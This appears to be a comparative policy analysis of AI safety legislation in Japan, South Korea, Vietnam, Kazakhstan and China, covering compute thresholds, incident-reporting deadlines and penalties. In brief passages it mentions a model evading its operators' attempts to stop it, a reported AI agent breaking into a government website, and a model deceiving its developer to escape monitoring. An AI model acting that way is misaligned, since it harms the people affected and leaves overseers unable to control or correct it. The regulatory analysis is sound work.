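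Foreign model developers are the harder case, and they matter most because Japan has no frontier developer of its own. Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, since they have offices and customers in the country and would like government contracts. All three spoke at the working group's hearing on 11 November 2026, along with three Japanese companies. But attending a hearing is a small commitment, especially for companies that want to influence a rule that may soon bind them. Another expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

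The government has even less influence over a developer with no business in Japan. In February 2025 officials warned ministries about using DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and similar services, partly because foreign authorities might censor or seize material on servers in their territory. They told civil servants to be careful and to consult the government's cybersecurity office, but demanded nothing of DeepSeek. Working group members also raised the problem of open-weight models, which anyone can download, from unknown developers. Guidance can't influence a developer nobody can identify, and a statute would be hard to enforce against one.

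For these reasons, the claim that soft law is binding in practice is fairly convincing for Japanese companies in regulated industries and less convincing for foreign developers with a commercial presence in Japan. There is no good reason to believe it is true for anyone else.

### The amendment that the government outlined in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the government no longer thought guidance was enough for the most capable models. It set up the working group out of concern that people might misuse high-performance AI, or that such AI might behave unexpectedly, and put lives at risk. Prime Minister Takaichi told an international conference on 9 November that Japan was reviewing the AI Promotion Act and related laws. Two days later officials gave the working group a draft with four elements, as 日本時事新聞 reports:

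- a duty on certain AI companies to take safety measures against specified risks
- reports from those companies to the government
- a government power to recommend that a company take the necessary measures
- a power to order it to do so, with penalties for disobedience

On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, describes a duty on providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Sina's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reports more broadly that companies developing and operating high-performance AI would have to take safety measures and report serious incidents, and that the threats the government wants to address include loss of control. A duty confined to cyberattacks would not cover a model that evades its operators'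 attempts to stop it.

Only one of these reports, *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), gives figures for the penalties. It describes fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey government orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. It also reports that the rules would apply to foreign developers, including DeepSeek. A frontier developer could easily afford such a fine, so the inspections and the possibility of prison would probably worry it more.

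The plan covers more of the duty test's questions than the current act does, but it covers several only partly. It would apply to companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance, which officials had not yet defined when they presented the draft. The working group's papers compared the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations with California's 10^26. One member expected the computation needed for a given capability to fall and wanted the law to consider measured capabilities as well. None of the accounts gives a deadline for reporting an incident. Under the draft of 11 November, a company would face punishment for disobeying an order but not for failing to take safety measures. It could therefore neglect its duty without penalty until officials noticed and ordered it to act. Members discussed emergency orders and direct punishment as ways to close this gap.

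Some members also warned against using AI law to address every problem that involves AI. One feared that companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether the duty applied to them. Another concern was that a law Japan could not enforce abroad would burden only Japanese companies.

Supporters of the original act could fairly reply that it is working as intended. Its supplementary provisions require the government to review it in light of international trends and social change, and officials have proposed binding rules only for the one area where they found that guidance falls short. But this approach depends on officials finding out when guidance fails. The current act doesn't require developers to report dangerous test results or serious incidents, so the government learns of them only if the developer discloses them or someone else discovers them.

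## South Korea: a safety duty behind a high computing threshold

South Korea has enacted the kind of duty that Japan has only outlined. Its AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026 along with an Enforcement Decree, a regulation that supplies numbers and definitions the act leaves open. Of the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, only South Korea and the EU had written binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI into their own law. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the safety duties on frontier AI a world first. That is somewhat overstated, since the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Whether the Korean duty applies to anyone depends largely on the computing threshold set in the decree.

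### What companies must do

Much of the act promotes AI, as in Japan. Its provisions on start-ups, small firms, research institutes and data centres come before the duties on companies, which begin at Article 31 (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). An amendment passed in December 2025 added more measures to promote AI. According to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026), the parts due to take effect in July 2026 encourage public bodies to adopt AI and help people who have trouble using it.

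Article 32 sets the safety duty for the most powerful AI, which the decree calls high-performance AI. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, and run a risk-management system that monitors safety accidents and responds to them. It must also submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. This is a real safety duty, but the standard is loose. Schwab and colleagues found that the act names no catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons or loss of control, so a developer has considerable freedom to decide which dangers to look for.

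Separate duties cover high-impact AI, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or loan screening. Under Article 34, the company needs plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users. It must also assign people to oversee the system and keep records of what it has done. The law firm Cooley (2026) adds that the company must try to assess the effect on fundamental rights before building the AI into a product. These duties have no compute threshold, so a small model that screens loan applicants can be high-impact. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a frontier model used for the same purpose could fall under both sets of rules.

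Companies are finding it hard to tell which uses of AI count as high-impact. In ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won gives the example of a bank that screens loans with a model it built itself. The bank provides customers with loans, not AI, so it might argue that the act doesn't apply and it need not tell applicants about the model. The argument looks weak because the act also covers businesses that provide services using AI, and a loan is arguably such a service. Kang's other examples raise harder questions about whether setting insurance premiums or automatically trading shares counts as high-impact, and how much influence an AI score must have when an employee makes the final decision. The government began revising its guideline on these questions in September 2026, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026).

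The act's testing provision, Article 30, is weaker than the statistics suggest. Schwab and colleagues count it as requiring developers to evaluate their models, but they write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty. The article's official title is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which suggests help for companies that want a certificate more than a requirement to get one.

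### Orders, fines and the defence exclusion

Under Article 40, the minister can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. If a company offers high-impact AI without the required measures, the minister can halt the service until they are in place. A company that disobeys an order faces an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Officials can therefore fine a company for neglecting Article 32 only after they discover the failure, issue an order, and the company disobeys it. Japan's draft amendment has the same weakness, but its reported fine is about thirty times as large.

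The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines, so fines were unlikely before January 2027. The sum would hardly matter to a frontier developer. An order to correct a violation is a more serious threat, because openly defying it could damage the company's standing with Korean customers and officials. Industry groups have taken the ministry's powers seriously. In December 2025 BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the government to suspend all the business duties in Articles 31 to 36. It also asked that officials be required to get a court's permission before inspecting a company's premises.

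The act reaches foreign companies more directly than Japan's does. Article 36 requires some of them to designate a representative in the country whom officials can contact. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US International Trade Administration, advises American firms to check whether they comply before launching a product there.

The act excludes AI systems used only for defence or national security. A general-purpose model that the army also uses would not qualify. The act leaves the details of the exclusion to the decree, so the government can adjust its boundaries without going back to the National Assembly. Schwab and colleagues found no other case in their dataset where a regulation had so much influence over a statute's scope.

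### The three conditions and the EU's presumption

Article 32 applies only if the AI meets three conditions at once. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026) lists them as follows:

- Its training has used at least 10^26 operations in total.
- It applies state-of-the-art AI technology.
- It risks having a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

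The threshold follows American practice. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required US developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's frontier law uses the same figure. But the Korean government added two conditions that require judgement. A company that has exceeded 10^26 can still argue that its model is no longer state-of-the-art, or that any harm would be too limited for the rules to apply. On a natural reading, a model could stop being covered once newer ones overtake it, even though it would be no less dangerous.

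The Korean threshold is 10^26, ten times the EU's 10^25. Exceeding it only makes it possible for the safety duty to apply, whereas exceeding the EU's creates a presumption that the provider has to rebut. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold.

It is less clear whether Korea can do the same. Schwab and colleagues say it can designate models, and the law firm Baker Botts described draft rules that covered systems above 10^26 operations "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". But the decree sets three conditions that must all hold, which appears to leave no way to cover a model below the computing threshold.

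A worked example shows how much difference the factor of ten makes. A common approximation for the computation used in training is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training software works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) operations, or about 3.6 × 10^25. That is more than three times the EU threshold but only 36 percent of the Korean one. Here is the same model with different amounts of training text:

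| Training tokens | Approximate operations | Above the EU line? | Above the Korean line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 trillion | 0.96 × 10^25 | No | No |
| 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 42 trillion | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The Korean duty could apply only if the developer trained the 400-billion-parameter model on nearly three times as much text, and the ministry might still have to show that the other two conditions were met.

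### Which models meet the conditions

No Korean model appears to meet the criteria for the safety duty. Schwab and colleagues included a country in their sample only if, according to published estimates, none of its developers had trained a model at or above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. South Korea qualified, as did France and Canada, although their leading developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, made those two borderline.

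The position of foreign models is less certain. The United States and China are not in the sample, which by the same criterion implies that some American and Chinese models have exceeded 10^26. The researchers don't name them, and exceeding the threshold satisfies only one of the three conditions. When the act took effect, Korean officials reportedly said that no model in Korea or abroad met the conditions. Developers have released more capable models since then, so that assessment may be out of date.

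Outsiders can't easily check which models Article 32 covers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. The other two conditions depend on judgements that a company can make privately, at least until the ministry investigates. Article 32 most likely covers a few foreign models or none, and no Korean ones.

### The missing duty to report accidents

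Article 32 requires a company to monitor and respond to safety accidents. The company must also submit the results of its safety work to the minister, but neither the act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting accidents when they happen.

In September 2026, according to ZDNet Korea, OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The government thought it had received too little information and now plans to make incident reporting compulsory. If an agent broke into a Korean ministry's website, the AI Framework Act would not require the developer to tell anyone.

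Under voluntary guidelines issued in 2026, financial companies should immediately notify the financial supervisor if an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has occurred or may occur. This reporting standard is unusually broad because it covers incidents that haven't happened yet. There is no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, and they don't apply to the company that trained the model unless it is a financial firm.

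In mid-2026 the ministry consulted on a notification, a binding rule under Article 32, that would fill much of the gap. According to BSA (2026), which commented on the draft on 24 August, the company would have to tell the ministry about an accident within 24 hours of learning of it. Within seven days of that first report it would have to describe its initial response, and within 15 days explain the cause, the damage, what it had done about any remaining danger and how it would prevent a repeat.

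The draft does well on the duty test because it specifies who must report, what the reports must contain and when they are due. The consequence of failing to report is less certain. A company would presumably receive an order from the minister, then a fine if it disobeyed. But the company could argue that Article 32 only mentions monitoring and responding to accidents, and that a notification can't add a duty to report them.

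BSA's complaint about what triggers a report is partly fair. The draft defines an accident in terms of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and the Korean constitution protects many rights, including property, privacy and the choice of an occupation. A company might therefore have to report a mistaken answer that affected somebody's privacy. BSA fears that companies would either flood the ministry with trivial reports or assess fewer risks to have less to report.

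BSA's remedy would make the duty too narrow, though. BSA wants it to cover specific harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. That could exclude a model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring but had not yet hurt anyone. California's law, which BSA cites in a footnote, treats such deception as a critical safety incident if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

The association also considers the deadlines too short. It points out that California generally allows 15 days and requires a report within 24 hours only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days does seem short for finding the cause of a complicated failure. Twenty-four hours is easier to defend, because in the first report a company only has to tell the ministry that an accident has happened. But BSA is right that the draft should specify whether the time limit starts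 when a company suspects an accident or when it confirms one.

BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notification until a study group on reforming the act finished its work. The group, which began in March 2026 and includes BSA, is expected to consider whether the compute threshold is still suitable and whether the duties should apply to models or systems. The ministry does not appear to have adopted the notification since. In mid-November, ZDNet Korea compared frontier AI rules and reported New York's 72-hour deadline for serious incidents. It reported no deadline for South Korea and described only the duties in the act and decree.

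### The case for a high threshold

Supporters of a high threshold want to spare smaller firms and concentrate on extreme risks. A developer can estimate its computation before training begins, so it knows whether it might have duties and can budget for them. A high threshold also lets a ministry with few AI specialists avoid examining hundreds of ordinary products.

The argument about smaller firms justifies having a threshold, but not one as high as 10^26. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model to the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take about seven million chip-hours and cost around $14 million, not counting salaries, failed experiments and data. Few small firms could afford that. At 10^26 the cost would be about $140 million. The higher threshold therefore mostly benefits large or well-funded developers, including any Korean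 ones that train models between the two thresholds.

Targeting extreme risk doesn't require such a high threshold either, because the decree already has a severity test that can exclude a large model that poses little danger. At a threshold of 10^25, the ministry would have more models to consider, but it could still limit the duty to those that might cause broad and serious harm.

South Korea may also have a more practical reason for the choice, since it wants its own companies to catch up with the leading developers. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told Seoul Shinmun that AI needs responsible development more than a slower pace. No known Korean model reaches the threshold, so the government can put frontier safety into law without burdening domestic firms. But where a model was developed doesn't affect how dangerous it is to Korean users.

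### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

As developers find more efficient training methods, they need less computation to reach the same level of capability. If the amount needed halved every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years. The Korean duty would not apply to a model trained with that smaller amount, even though the model would be just as dangerous as today's.

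The computation needed for training also depends on a model's design, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time would need about 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers, and this computation is not part of training.

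The draft notification would count the computation used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. A company that pushed a model over the threshold by substantially modifying it would take on all the duties in Article 32. BSA objects that such a company may know very little about how the original developer trained the model. Imposing the duties on that company would be unfair, but this should rarely happen. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly one forty-thousandth of the threshold. The problem would arise only if the model were already very close to the threshold or the training run were much larger.

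The think tank ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) objects to the threshold from the opposite direction. It calls compute thresholds a blunt obligation and prefers oversight based on how systems perform. Leading developers already do something similar. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tighten controls when a model reaches a certain level of capability. Performance is a better guide to danger than computation, but measuring it requires testing the model. If a law applied only to models that had already shown dangerous capabilities, a developer could avoid it by not testing for them.

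A fixed threshold can cover large models that are fairly harmless and miss smaller ones that are dangerous. In the EU, a provider can rebut the presumption for a harmless large model, and the Commission can designate a dangerous smaller one. South Korea's extra conditions help only with the harmless large models. They narrow the rule, even though the growing efficiency of training is a reason to widen it.

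Some legislators want to change this. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the act between late June and early August. One, from the opposition lawmaker Kim Seong-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that current law has only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate safety regime for high-risk models. They seem to think Article 32 does little, which is understandable if it applies to hardly any models.

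The bill was still at an early stage in August. The threshold is in the decree and not the act, so the government could lower it, or require only one of the three conditions instead of all three, without waiting for the National Assembly.

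## Vietnam, Kazakhstan and China: statutes that leave the safety rules to later instruments

South Korea's legislators left the compute threshold to a decree, which the government had ready when the act took effect. Lawmakers in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and China have left much more to ministers, regulators and standards bodies, so reading only the statutes gives a misleading picture of these countries' rules. Vietnam's AI law looks stricter than the rules companies currently have to meet. China's statute looks almost empty, but Chinese regulators have made companies test chatbots for years.

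### Vietnam's industry law and AI law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed two laws on AI within six months. The Digital Technology Industry Law of June 2025 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as a statute to promote and regulate the digital technology sector, particularly semiconductors, AI and digital assets. It gives companies preferences in public procurement, lets them test new products under official supervision, and offers incentives for projects such as AI data centres.

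The industry law's main AI rules, in Chapter IV, were in force for two months. On 10 December 2025, before they took effect, the National Assembly passed a dedicated AI law that repealed the chapter from 1 March 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam artificial intelligence law foundation and outlook* (2026) notes that the new law replaced the industry law's entire general framework for AI. The incentives remained, and the AI law entitles AI companies to the highest level of support available under the industry law and several other laws.

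The government's news portal published an English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law sorts AI systems into three tiers:

- High-risk systems could cause significant harm to life, health, people's rights, the public interest or national security.
- Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate users who don't realise that they are dealing with AI or with something it generated.
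- Low-risk systems are all the others.

Providers classify their own systems before putting them into use. They must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of any they classify as high-risk or medium-risk. The medium tier covers only deception, so a system's ability to find software vulnerabilities, for example, doesn't affect whether it is classified as medium-risk.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical records and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene. Before the system goes into service, the provider or an outside body must verify that it meets these requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Article 7 forbids disabling or obstructing the mechanisms for human control. These are safety duties, and they go well beyond anything in Japan's promotion law.

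Vietnam's enacted AI law does not define general-purpose models. It mentions them only in its articles on infrastructure and technology, as something for the state to fund and develop. A draft dated 10 October 2025, VIBonline's *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao* (2025), had defined them as highly general models that can perform many kinds of task and serve as a base for other systems.

The infrastructure chapter mostly requires the state to invest in computing capacity, shared data, testing platforms and language models for Vietnamese and minority languages, and lets small firms get vouchers to use them. One provision restricts companies by allowing the Prime Minister to list important AI applications in essential sectors, which must then run on national AI infrastructure "to ensure safety, security, and control capabilities". Hosting an application in an approved data centre may make it easier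 for officials to shut down, but does not reduce its errors.

### What the Vietnamese decrees added

Articles 9 to 14 of the AI law contain most of its safety duties, and every one of them ends by instructing the government to supply the details. The main implementing instruments for the two laws are as follows:

| Instrument | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Decree 353 | Issued 31 December 2025 | Details of the industry law |
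| Decree 142 | In force 1 May 2026 | Risk classification, conformity assessment, labels and incident reports under the AI law |
| Decision 33 | In force 15 August 2026 | The list of high-risk AI systems |
| Decree 401 | In force 22 December 2026 | Fines in the digital technology industry |

Decree 142 made the biggest difference to incident reporting. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins explains the new deadlines in Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). Here is the duty test for the AI law alone and for the law with the decree:

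| Question | AI law alone | AI law with Decree 142 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Developers, providers, deployers and users | Providers and deployers must file the reports |
| What triggers the duty? | An event that causes significant harm or risks causing it | Incidents such as a death, serious harm to health, major property damage or disruption of essential services |
| What must they do, and to what standard? | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; everyone must notify the authorities | Also preserve logs and data, and file a preliminary and a follow-up report |
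| By when? | "Promptly" | 72 hours for urgent incidents, five working days for other serious ones, and 15 days for the follow-up |
| What follows if they do not? | Sanctions for the government to specify; possible suspension or recall of the system | The same, with no scale of fines in the decree |

With the decree, Vietnam's incident-reporting duty is one of the more complete anywhere. It covers all AI systems, with no compute threshold. The government relaxed the reporting deadlines before it issued the final text, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

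The AI law requires companies to report through a national online portal, but Tilleke & Gibbins found on 5 June that the portal had not launched and that officials had announced no formal alternative. A company with 72 hours to report a death might not have known where to send the report. Providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems were supposed to use the same portal to notify the ministry of their classifications.

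Vietnam's duties for high-risk systems have taken longer to start working. The law firm VCI Legal explains in *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) that the decree defines high-risk systems as those on a list issued by the Prime Minister. The decree took effect on 1 May, but the list didn't until 15 August. For those three and a half months, providers had a detailed account of how to manage high-risk systems but no official list of them in effect. VCI Legal also found it unclear which organisations were licensed to carry out conformity assessments.

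Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) describes the 46 systems on the list. Transport accounts for 31, including autonomous driving, air traffic management and collision avoidance. Seven are in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in the courts. Most of the examples are systems that act without a person checking first, such as software that approves a loan without a credit officer or a surgical robot that changes its treatment without confirmation from medical staff. This is a sensible criterion, because human review is often the last chance to catch a mistake.

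The decree's classification rules are a poor way to find dangerous general-purpose models, however. They don't apply to an AI model unless it forms part of a specific system, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high medium and low*. A developer that only supplies a model for other firms to build on would therefore have nothing to classify. A public chatbot is a system, but none of the six sectors covers general assistants. The closest entry is for systems that generate self-study material and draw on uncontrolled data sources. A chatbot might therefore be classified as high-risk because students use it for homework, but its ability to help with a cyberattack would not affect its classification.

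The transition dates postpone the duties further. Providers and deployers of listed systems that were already running on 15 August 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. The deadline is also 1 March 2027 for new systems that start operating within six months of 15 August, so the deadline for a surgical robot that a hospital switched on in July 2026 is six months later than for one it switched on in September. At the beginning of December 2026, no listed system had passed its deadline.

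### Vietnam's missing fines

Under a draft of Vietnam's AI law, large organisations that committed serious violations could have been fined a percentage of their previous year's global revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law*. The enacted law gives no figures for fines. Article 29 provides for administrative sanctions, criminal prosecution and compensation, and leaves the details of the administrative sanctions to the government.

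The government does not appear to have issued a penalty decree for the AI law, so failing to report a fatal AI accident seems to carry no fine yet. Decree 401, which takes effect on 22 December, covers the digital technology industry, the subject of the older law. *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, 2026), in the official newspaper, reports maximum fines of 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million (about $7,600) for organisations. *Làm giả hồ sơ để hưởng ưu đãi công nghệ số* (Hạ Chi, 2026), in the business press, takes its headline from one of the violations, forging documents to obtain incentives for key digital technologies.

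This is weaker evidence of the government's priorities than it seems, because Vietnamese statutes commonly leave administrative fines to decrees, and Decree 401 itself arrives almost a year after the industry law took effect. If fines under the AI law took equally long, they would begin in February 2027, shortly before the first deadline for high-risk systems.

In the meantime, officials can also order a company to suspend, recall or reassess a system after an incident, and they can halt a system during its transition period if it could cause serious harm. An order to withdraw a product from the Vietnamese market would cost a large provider far more than $7,600. But officials have to learn of the danger first, and for that they rely on incident reports.

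### Kazakhstan's risk classes and prohibitions

Kazakhstan's President signed the country's AI law on 17 November 2025. It took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). It was the first dedicated AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, 2026). The state's legal database has an unofficial English translation (Republic of Kazakhstan, *On Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

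The law's three risk classes are unusual in that they are based on the effects of a system's "disruption or termination". For a minimal-risk system, the effect on users would be small. Disruption of a medium-risk system could make users less efficient or cause them moral harm or material damage. Disruption of a high-risk system could lead to an emergency or have serious consequences for defence, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives.

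This approach suits software that runs a power station, because people depend on it continuing to work. It is badly suited to a chatbot that works perfectly and explains how to make a poison, because nobody would suffer if that chatbot went offline. A ministry could interpret "disruption" to include malfunction, which would cover a medical system that gives wrong doses, but it would be harder to interpret it to include a capable system that does exactly what a malicious user asks. Owners and holders classify their own systems under the general rules for information technology.

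The Kazakh law separately classifies AI systems by autonomy. With a low-autonomy system, a person always makes the final choice. A medium-autonomy system decides for itself, but people can correct or cancel its decisions. With a highly autonomous system, people cannot do so, because the design excludes it or because it is technically impossible. The ability to stop a system is a central safety property, and few national laws define its absence so plainly. But the law leaves the "specifics" of creating and operating highly autonomous systems to other laws, and doesn't itself ban them or set conditions for them.

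The outright prohibitions concern seven other capabilities:

- manipulating people in ways that distort their behaviour and may cause harm
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, to cause harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, with exceptions
- collecting or processing personal data illegally
- classifying people by biometric data in order to discriminate against them
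- detecting emotions without consent, with exceptions
- creating and distributing output that Kazakh law prohibits

The ban on manipulation is the closest of these to the loss-of-control risks that worry safety researchers. The last item could cover instructions for making a weapon if another law forbids distributing them, but the AI law would then add little beyond applying the existing ban to the system as well as its user.

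### What Kazakh owners must do

Article 11 contains the most demanding safety clause in the three countries' statutes. Systems must meet safety and reliability requirements that "exclude the possibility of unforeseen consequences or abuse". No company could comply with this literally, since people can abuse almost any useful tool and nobody can prove that a complex system will never surprise its users. Because every company would be in breach, officials would have to choose which ones to pursue or, more probably, would ignore the clause.

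Article 18 is more practical, requiring owners and holders to identify the known and predictable risks of their system, assess them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and update this work at least once a year. If they find that a prohibited situation may arise, they must act immediately, shutting the system down if necessary. Article 15 adds duties to protect the system against failures and unauthorised access and to keep documentation.

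The statute alone does fairly well on the duty test. Owners and holders must act throughout the system's life and meet an annual deadline for updates. Article 18 also sets out the steps of a risk assessment, but no standard for how safe the system must be afterwards. Still, the duty has three weak points.

The law defines neither "owner" nor "holder". If a Kazakh bank builds a customer service tool on a foreign company's model, the bank is presumably the tool's owner, but it cannot test how that model was trained. The law also defines a model as a software product developed to perform "specialized tasks", which hardly fits a general-purpose model.

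No one outside the company has to see the results either, so a company can manage its risks badly for years without the authorities finding out. The AI law does not require anyone to report accidents, and owners need an audit only if they want their system on a government list of trusted high-risk systems. The audit examines training data and checks for prohibited capabilities.

The other weakness of Kazakhstan's AI law is that it leaves the consequences of violations to other legislation. Article 30 provides that violations entail liability under the laws of Kazakhstan, and Article 24 refers victims to the Civil Code. An owner therefore has to look outside the AI law to find the penalty for skipping a risk assessment. The companion law signed the same day, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), amended other statutes on AI and digitalisation.

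The implementing rules can fix only some of this. The ministry responsible for AI must approve a list of documents that owners have to keep, depending on how much their system affects safety and rights. Once the list applies, inspectors can check whether an owner has the required documents. General information technology law already contains other rules. For instance, it requires high-risk systems that count as critical information infrastructure to meet the information security requirements for state systems, which helps protect them against hackers. But none of these rules requires an owner to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and the rules on highly autonomous systems would need legislation.

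The law's treatment of energy is an even clearer example of a duty without content. Article 8(3) requires that AI systems be created and operated "taking into account energy efficiency" and the desire to reduce environmental harm. It sets no limit on consumption, no method of measurement and no duty to publish a figure. It also does not specify who must comply, and a company could satisfy it by considering its electricity use and changing nothing. A precise standard would have improved the environmental rule without adding a safety duty.

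### China's general clause and its older rules

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Under the new Article 20, the state supports AI research, training data, computing infrastructure and key technologies such as algorithms. The state is also to improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety regulation.

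Article 20 fails the duty test almost completely. It names only the state and has no trigger, standard, deadline or penalty, so a model developer can't breach it. The same amendment raised the maximum fine for some especially serious cybersecurity violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), but those fines are for breaches of network security duties elsewhere in the law.

Yet Chinese companies had enforceable safety duties more than two years before Article 20 existed. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, effective 15 August. The measures are departmental rules, which are legally binding, and they rest on older statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

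Article 17 of the measures requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator if their public generative AI services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This requirement covers most popular chatbots. Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem (for example, by training the model further) and report it to the authorities. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, or impose penalties under the older statutes.

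China's national cybersecurity standards committee set the numerical thresholds for the assessment in a February 2024 technical document, which later became the basis of a national standard. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in a separate set that it should not answer.

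With these rules, China does much better on the duty test. The responsible party, the trigger and the consequences are clear, and the standard is more specific than anything in Vietnam's or Kazakhstan's law. The rules also require assessment before launch.

Many of the 31 risks the tests cover concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. Some of the required tests could catch a chatbot that encourages violence, but the regime does much more to control what a model says to the public than to find out what it can do. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, a rate that may be tolerable for rude answers but not for answers that explain how to make a nerve agent.

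The measures also exclude companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could use a powerful model internally, or sell access to it only abroad, without completing the assessment. Japan's sector laws leave a similar gap. China's lower-level rules do impose substantial requirements, but they cover less than the phrase "safety regulation" in Article 20 suggests.

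### Whether delegation is a good idea

The best reason to leave technical detail out of a statute is that it dates quickly. A list of dangerous AI systems written into law in 2022 might have missed most of today's chatbots. Vietnam's Prime Minister can revise Decision 33 without asking the National Assembly, and the government can adjust the documents that companies submit when it finds duplication. Decree 142 already lets providers use a data-protection assessment in place of a risk classification file, and it keeps many office tools and internal systems out of the higher tiers.

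Ministries can also work quickly, but so can legislatures. Speed depends on whether the people in charge want a rule. Vietnam's government issued Decree 142 less than five months after the National Assembly passed the AI law, and the National Assembly replaced the industry law's AI chapter before that chapter had taken effect.

Governments also use the argument from technical change to defer more than it justifies. It applies best to one of the duty test's five questions, what companies must do and to what standard, because test methods and benchmarks keep changing. It sometimes applies to the trigger, as when a compute threshold becomes outdated. It is hard to see how progress in AI could make obsolete a 72-hour reporting deadline, a fine, or the rule that the company which trained a model must report its accidents. Vietnam's legislators could have written the deadline into Article 12 and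 left the format of the report to a decree. They could also have set a maximum fine, as the drafters of the revenue-based penalty intended, and let the government set the amount for each violation.

Delay is the most obvious risk. Until a delegated rule is issued, companies may have nothing definite to comply with, and officials cannot enforce it. In Vietnam, the wait can also affect victims. Under Article 29, the deployer of a high-risk system must compensate people the system harms, even if the deployer followed all the rules. A victim injured in June 2026 would have had trouble relying on this because no list was in force to show that the system was high-risk. In Kazakhstan, the wait for rules on highly autonomous systems could be much longer because Article 17 sets no deadline for writing them.

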